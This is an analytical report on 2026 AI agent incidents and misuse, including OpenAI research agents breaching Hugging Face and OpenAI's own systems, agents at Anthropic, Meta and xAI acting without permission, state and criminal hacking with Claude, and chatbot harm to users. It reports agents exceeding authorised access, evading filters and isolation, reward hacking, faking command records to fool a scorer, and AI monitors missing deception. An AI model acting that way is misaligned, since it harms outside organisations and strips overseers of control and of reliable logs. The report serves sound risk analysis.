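| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents were still using a message board a month later |
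| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's internal network | Staff traced this to ExploitGym but advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The package store crashed, and staff found that agents had gained administrator rights over it | OpenAI replaced the store, blocked some routes into it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
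| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff connected it with Hugging Face the next day and stopped the test |

The final alert was about agents attacking OpenAI. In one run on 19 July, agents based on a different model found a key earlier agents had left behind. They used it to make themselves administrators again, then gained control of a cluster of OpenAI's machines. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public the next day. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down a related version it had missed.

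### Other incidents in 2026

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had misconfigured. Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), reports that a malicious software package from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The tests dated back to April, so Anthropic took months to tell the public.

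A later disclosure by Anthropic involved less hacking. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents gave Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, submitted a federal form despite instructions not to, and used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying. Hardly any of this takes advanced skill, and a false accusation could seriously harm the person it names. The admissions are credible because Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent such embarrassing cases, but outsiders can't tell how many others it left out.

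AISI, an outside evaluator, found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs with live internet access. This figure is unusually useful because most disclosures describe something that went wrong without saying how many runs went as intended. At that rate, about 8 per cent of runs, a company that carried out 50 runs would have about a 99 per cent chance of at least one such action, if runs were independent. The count alone doesn't show how harmful the actions were.

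There is much less evidence about an incident involving an Australian government system. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, and that Australia had begun a forensic investigation. Unauthorised access to a government server is serious even if the agent changed nothing important, but a short report on a small news site is weak evidence of how much harm it did.

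The case involving Google's model came from an experiment by an outside research company, Trajectory Labs. In October it asked agents to find the official answers to made-up mathematics problems, supposedly from FrontierMath, a test run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrators' login details and private test records, and some posed as staff. After the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents found the real one and went back to it.

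Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this. Nobody had told the agents to hack anything, but an agent ordered never to give up on an impossible task is likely to look for forbidden methods. The researchers wanted to see what agents would do with such a task, and apparently did not make sure that the agents could reach only a copy of the website.

Agents in ordinary products have also acted without permission. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* relays a Reuters report that Meta's agent Muse read an employee's private Signal messages. The employee said they had not given it access to other apps. Reuters saw more than 24 internal posts about unprompted actions by Muse. Meta called the Signal cases isolated and blamed hallucinations, meaning false output, for several of the other reports. The same article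 says two of xAI's Grok Bot agents tried 31 times in five days to open employees' accounts at the security company NewCore. They obtained no data. One of them continued after its owner had told it four times not to act on its own.

In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injection.

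Public records probably miss many incidents. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes Manifold Security's list of 59 publicly reported cases. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, and only 12 per cent of the disclosures gave the exact model and version. In a survey by another security company, Salt Security, about half of the respondents had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an agent in the past year. The survey is much weaker evidence because it includes suspicions, and both companies sell protection against such problems.

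People can also wrongly suspect AI of causing technical failures. After failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase in November, the US homeland security secretary repeated a contact's theory that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators and companies traced the failures to causes such as a router installation and a software bug.

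### Loss of control or bad configuration?

Stuart Russell thinks that "significant loss of control events" are already happening. Hindustan Times reports that he gave the Hugging Face attack as his example at a conference in November and emphasised that the agents had also taken over part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. OpenAI calls the attack "an outlier scenario" and attributes it to impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their assignments.

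Several facts support Russell. OpenAI had told the agents which methods they could use and had tried to isolate them, but neither measure worked. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Agents rarely refused to take part. Replacing the package store in July delayed the agents by only a few days, because they found new ways to communicate and reach the internet.

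The attack also fits the theory that almost any goal gives a system a reason to gather resources. Passing a hacking test is a very limited goal, but more access gave the agents more ways to look for a cheat. METR found that 66 of the 100 agents it examined showed a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure.

OpenAI's account of the training also supports the theory's claim that a system's goals are a by-product of what developers reward. In one training task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent discovered that it could give itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during a training run that contributed to the research model.

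Other facts support the explanation that OpenAI configured the test badly. It switched off the usual safeguards and gave agents impossible tasks, very long working times and shared access to the package store. California sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of testing highly capable models without proper oversight, an accusation that blames people rather than machines. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write its technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

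METR's findings contain no evidence that the agents wanted power over people or tried to stay in operation indefinitely. Some agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, because the results might help other agents cheat. One of them reasoned that its own chances were already close to zero, so its agreement is weak evidence of selflessness and even weaker evidence of a survival instinct. The agents' willingness to help each other is still worrying, because agents that readily cooperate with any others they find are much harder to isolate.

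The agents' attempts at deception were also fairly limited. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, but the examples METR found were small tests of the technique. When agents wrote about tampering with transcripts, they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not human investigators. That makes a plot against people less likely, although the same logs could mislead a person who later relied on them.

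Both explanations are largely right. Bad configuration helps explain why the agents went wrong, and once they had, OpenAI had lost control of them. A developer can lose control of a system that has no plans of its own. The disagreement matters more for predicting future incidents. If configuration was the main problem, incidents should become rare once developers repair their tests and restore their safeguards, but if training increasingly rewards agents for getting round obstacles, more capable models may find ways past the repairs.

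OpenAI has some evidence for the optimistic prediction. In a later experiment, the tendency to attack computer infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when models ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers use. That reduction would prevent many incidents, but a popular product runs far more often than a test. If one run in 20 went out of bounds during testing, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 2,000, or 500 in every million. The experiment also used a hacking test similar to the one that had just failed, so it doesn't show how well the safeguards work elsewhere. The cases at Meta and xAI involved products that people were already using.

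### What the pauses show about control

Developers paused or delayed some training after the summer's incidents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in the training that prepared its latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

These measures did not end the problem. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and soon paused all other tool-based training and testing of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. It is encouraging that OpenAI caught the September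 case quickly enough to stop the run, but the agent still got out after two months of repairs.

Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. This is the best evidence that developers still had control, because OpenAI found the fault before customers had the model and gave up a valuable product launch.

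Withholding a model from customers wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The research model behind it was never meant for release, and the attack happened during a safety test. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July also happened during tests. A rule that applies only when a company launches a product wouldn't protect outsiders from a model that gets out during testing.

Slow detection is an even greater weakness. The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours, but OpenAI took about eight days from their first commands there to notice the activity that led it to them. The first improvised messages had appeared in May, so OpenAI had more than eight weeks to recognise the habit before the attack.

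OpenAI plans to use AI to monitor agents' reasoning more closely, and says that its existing review system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. METR's experience suggests that such monitoring will help but still needs human oversight. METR used AI to review more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, which people could not have done by reading them all, but the AI made mistakes and sometimes described the agents' behavior too charitably. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-looking description, and the AI reviewer failed to make clear that this was deceptive.

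Once OpenAI recognised what was happening, it could shut the agents down because they were running on its own computers. An agent that had copied its model to machines elsewhere would keep running after such a shutdown, and a delay of eight days would give it much more time to copy itself.

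## Records of criminal misuse and of harm to users

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, but criminals and spies do tell chatbots to attack people. Developers and regulators have recorded some of the results. Other records concern people who were harmed just by talking to a chatbot.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude to break into computer networks. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

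The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also divided the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent, such as scanning a network or checking a password. A program around Claude supplied standard hacking tools, most of them freely available, and kept track of the attack between tasks. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

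| Stage | Claude's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Named the targets and persuaded Claude to take part |
| Getting in | Found a flaw and wrote code to exploit it (1 to 4 hours) | Read the findings and approved the attack (2 to 10 minutes) |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and tested where they worked | Reviewed the passwords and approved access to sensitive systems |
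| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by value (2 to 6 hours) | Approved what to steal (5 to 20 minutes) |

At the slow end of these ranges, a person spent 30 minutes on two stages that took Claude ten hours, so one person could supervise 16 such targets in an eight-hour day. The real number was probably lower, because the attackers had to check Claude's results. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic regards the need for checking as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

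Some outside experts doubted the account. Dan Tentler, who runs the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get these models to do things nobody else could. Anthropic's report contained none of the technical traces, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, that would have helped other defenders check it. Anthropic also first claimed thousands of requests per second in its announcement, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

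The 80 to 90 per cent also measures how much of the work Claude did, not how important that work was. People chose the targets and decided when to break in and what to take. No one knows how many of the 30 targets the same group would have broken into without Claude. But even if Anthropic's percentage is too high, a chatbot did much of the work in real break-ins at well-defended organisations, which is stronger evidence than success on a practice network with no defenders.

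### Later threat reports

People other than skilled spies also used Claude this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes cases including a large extortion operation, North Koreans who used Claude to get jobs by fraud, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written. From March 2025 to March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts that it linked to malicious hacking. Of these, 560 (about two thirds) had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

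*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes attackers who relied more on agents. One espionage group, apparently Russian, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. Detection used to force attackers to build new tools, but this group had automated most of that work.

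Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters group broke into a software company and took data from about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another break-in, the attackers used one developer's stolen key to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

These cases are easier for others to check than the 2025 campaign. Anthropic published technical traces of the Russian group, and Microsoft had described one of the group's methods, an attack through hotel Wi-Fi, in July. But Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they "aren't typical misuse". OpenAI found in its October 2025 threat report that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models.

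AI could do a lot of damage just by speeding up existing kinds of attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre predicted in May 2025 that AI would almost certainly make intrusions more effective and more frequent up to 2027. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, also think the danger lies less in new kinds of attack than in the same attacks hitting many more targets at once. They cite the security company CrowdStrike, which found that activity by attackers who use AI rose 89 per cent between 2024 and 2025. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it would rise if more of the existing criminals started using AI, even if they made no more attacks than before.

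### Biological research

Anthropic's 2026 report also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research on viruses or toxins that could serve either medicine or weapons. The scientists reached Claude through channels that hid their location, because Anthropic doesn't offer its service in their countries. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries and does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. NDTV goes further, referring to attempts to use Anthropic's and Google's models for "developing biological weapons".

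Anthropic's filters blocked some of the work or restricted it to weaker models. They let other work through by design, because Anthropic built them to keep novices from acquiring known weapons, and this work was done by trained researchers studying something new. The operators of one service responded to the filters by using a competitor's model for the requests Claude refused.

In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic does not regard the cases as evidence that Claude has made a biological attack imminent. The cases show that the people with the most to gain from a chatbot, who already have laboratories and training, are using one. The randomised laboratory trial tested only novices, so its reassuring result doesn't apply to this group.

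### The attacks on South Korean banks

News of break-ins at South Korean financial companies emerged on 30 September 2026. Seven companies had lost personal data within days, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). Smalley (2026) reports in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that at least 68,000 people were affected, about 25,000 of them customers of Shinhan Bank. President Lee Jae Myung said there were signs of AI agents in at least some of the attacks.

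The main sign of AI use in the Korean bank hacks was a trace of Artex, a free program that automates security testing, on a server that investigators believe the attackers used. Artex can connect to models from DeepSeek, OpenAI or Anthropic, according to The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026). The program is in Chinese, but anybody can download it. A week after the first reports, nobody had identified the attackers.

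Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, argues that people could hardly have attacked so many companies in a few days without AI. This is plausible but not conclusive, because the attackers probably also tried passwords stolen in earlier breaches, and criminals were automating such attempts long before chatbots existed.

The attackers got in through systems used by loan agents and outside contractors, which were less well protected than the banks' core systems. The head of South Korea's financial regulator said there was no indication that they had taken data that could be used directly for payments, although fraudsters could use the data to deceive customers. According to The Straits Times' *AI tools suspected in South Korea’s Shinhan Bank hack, Yonhap says*, an earlier breach at the online retailer Coupang affected more than 33 million accounts. That is almost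 500 times as many. These attacks were new because they hit so many companies in quick succession, not because of the amount of damage.

Mediafax reproduced a social media post of 3 November that presented the attacks as part of a "Black October" of more than ten attacks on banks and money systems around the world. The South Korean entry is fairly well supported, since seven companies lost data and two more banks detected attempts. The other entries should not count as evidence until a bank, a regulator or a major news organisation confirms each of them. Several don't mention AI, and the post also includes a manhole explosion outside the World Bank.

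### Could hackers destroy confidence in banks?

A bank lends out most of the money its customers deposit, so even a healthy bank can fail if too many customers withdraw their money at once. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank collapsed after customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, in one day. No hacker was involved, but the worry is that a large cyberattack could cause the same kind of panic at several banks at the same time, particularly if they depend on the same software.

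In May 2026, the International Monetary Fund warned in *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* that extreme losses from a cyberattack could leave banks short of funding and raise doubts about their solvency. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, name three growing risks to markets: cyberattacks, a fall in AI-related share prices, and a sharper rise in governments' borrowing costs. But the IMF also said that these risks "by themselves do not necessarily threaten financial stability", according to MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. They become dangerous when they set off other weaknesses, such as heavy borrowing.

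LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns* reports that the Bank's financial stability committee said the summer's incidents at AI companies reinforced its call for firms to prepare. In October the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said that society cannot function without trust in money. At the same event the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, recalled that people in communist Bulgaria had kept their dollars in a shoebox under the bed, and feared that many might do so again. The "Black October" post used her remark as a warning about AI-assisted attacks on banks. A1.ro's *FMI trage un semnal de alarmă*, which follows a report in the Guardian, shows that she was talking about online fraud against ordinary people. Such fraud would erode confidence more slowly than a bank run, and banks could respond by refunding victims.

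The severity of the harm depends partly on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. The Bank of England found this unclear in July, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). Sayash Kapoor, who doubts most predictions of catastrophe, told WIRED that attackers could have a temporary advantage in the next few years because defences need time to adapt, Mediafax reports. This follows from his theory that organisations adopt technology slowly. For example, a bank has to test a software update before installing it on payment systems, while a criminal can try a new tool right away.

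Some evidence supports him. The IMF said that in more than 70 per cent of cases so far in 2026, software makers had almost no time to repair a flaw before somebody exploited it, up 20 percentage points from a year earlier. The figure covers attackers using any tools, so it doesn't show how much of the increase is due to AI. A "temporary" advantage could also last long enough for one very large attack. Even so, the likely worst case is a financial crisis, which people would survive, though it could easily cost more than the $100 billion that the Delphi panel counted as catastrophic.

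### Delusions, suicides and lawsuits

Chatbots also harm people who are not trying to misuse them. *Ask ChatGPT* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) cites a survey in which 10 per cent of users said that following ChatGPT's guidance had harmed them, while 70 per cent found it helpful. The paper also describes sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. This probably comes from the ratings that developers use in training, because people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a true one. Most users find constant agreement merely annoying, but it can strengthen the beliefs of someone who is losing touch with reality.

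Psychiatrists in San Francisco described a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had no history of psychosis, but she had been sleeping badly and taking prescribed stimulants, either of which can contribute to it. In another published case, a 60-year-old man consulted ChatGPT and then replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide, which is poisonous in such amounts. He developed paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors were confident that bromide had made him ill, but they never saw the conversation, so they couldn't confirm what ChatGPT had told him.

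Families have sued chatbot companies over suicides. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, after the death of her 14-year-old son. The company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death, saying that he had been at risk for years and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In November 2025 OpenAI faced seven more lawsuits in California, four of them over suicides.

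A saved conversation is excellent evidence of what a chatbot wrote and can reveal a serious failure, but it is much weaker evidence of what would have happened without the chatbot. A lawsuit begins with one side's allegations, which remain untested if the case settles.

### More than a million people a week

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many of its users showed signs of a crisis. In a given week, about 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the numbers of people were

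0.0007 × 800 million = 560,000

0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million

The two groups may overlap. The estimates are also imprecise, because OpenAI used automated tools to search for something very rare. If those tools wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, they would add 400,000 people to the count. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change the results significantly.

Even accurate numbers wouldn't show that ChatGPT had harmed anyone, because they include people who were already in distress when they began using it and people whom it helped. A service with 800 million users will have many people in crisis among them. More than 700,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users, about a tenth of humanity, died by suicide at the average rate, there would be over 1,300 suicides among them every week even if ChatGPT had no effect.

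The natural comparison is with how common suicidal planning is in general, but it turns out to be hard to make. American health officials estimated that 3.8 million adults, or about 1.5 per cent, made a suicide plan in 2022. If such a period typically lasts five weeks, the share of adults in one during any given week is

1.5% × 5/52 ≈ 0.14%

which is almost exactly OpenAI's figure. If it lasts one week, the share is 0.03 per cent, and ChatGPT's users would seem to be five times as likely to plan suicide as everyone else. ChatGPT's users also differ from American adults in age and country, and many people would never tell a chatbot about such plans. To find out whether chatbots cause crises, researchers would have to follow similar people who do and don't use them, for much longer than the few weeks that trials of dependence have lasted.

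ChatGPT's answers to people in distress are a better measure of OpenAI's own conduct. In a test using deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the company judged 91 per cent of an updated model's answers acceptable, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. If 9 per cent of 1.2 million people a week received an unacceptable answer, that would be 108,000 people. The true number should be lower, because most conversations are easier than those in the test, but it would still far exceed the number of cases that have reached doctors or courts.

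### How much the records miss

The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned are only the ones it caught. Without knowing how many people tried to misuse Claude, nobody can calculate how often its safeguards work. An increase in bans could mean more crime or better detection. Anthropic also cannot see what people do with rival models, or with models they download and run on their own computers, which no company monitors.

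Records of crime have no comparison group either. Hackers stole data and extorted money on a large scale before chatbots existed, so even a complete list of AI-assisted attacks would not show how many would have happened without AI.

Nearly all the detailed evidence of hacking comes from companies describing the misuse of their own products. These reports embarrass the companies but also advertise what the products can do, so outside confirmation, such as Microsoft's report on the hotel attacks, makes the evidence much stronger.

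The public AI Incident Database gives a broader picture, with cases its editors collect mainly from news reports. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 of its incidents for 2024, 56 per cent more than the year before. Over the same period, journalists became more interested in AI and people used it more, and either change could raise the count. If the number of users had doubled and the share of incidents reported had stayed the same, incidents per user would have fallen by about a fifth. Researchers can use such databases to learn how things go wrong, but the counts are a poor measure of how often this happens.

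### Do many small harms point to a catastrophe?

Small harms can add up to a large total. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024. If AI were responsible for a fifth of that amount every year, the losses it caused would reach $100 billion in about 30 years. That would be a serious loss to society, but people would have time to adapt, unlike in a sudden disaster. The losses also wouldn't count as a catastrophe under California's law, which requires the damage to come from one incident.

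Small incidents may also give some indication of how likely a big one is. Losses from many kinds of disaster roughly follow a power law, in which

number of incidents above x = N × (x₀/x)^α

where N is the number above some smaller size x₀, and α determines how quickly large incidents become rare. Suppose criminals using AI cause 1,000 incidents that each cost more than $1 million. If α is 1, one of them should exceed $1 billion, and there is about a 1 per cent chance of one that exceeds $100 billion. If α is 0.5, about three should exceed $100 billion. Nobody has good enough records to tell which value is closer for AI-assisted attacks. The method also assumes that big attacks work like small ones, which is reasonable for the spread of malware. It makes no sense for human extinction, since stealing more and more customer records doesn't bring anyone closer to it.

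Harm to users through conversation is mostly a separate matter from the risk of AI catastrophe, because even a million troubled conversations are not evidence that chatbots seek power or could seize it. Each suicide still devastates a family, and companies should prevent such deaths whether or not AI ever threatens humanity.

Records of harm to users are relevant to whether developers can predict what their models will do. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It even praised users who said they had stopped taking their medication. The company's tests had looked good, and it released the update although some of its testers felt that something was slightly off. The flaw reached hundreds of millions of people at once. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because users noticed the flattery and posted examples, but they might well have missed a change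 that made the chatbot manipulative in a less obvious way.
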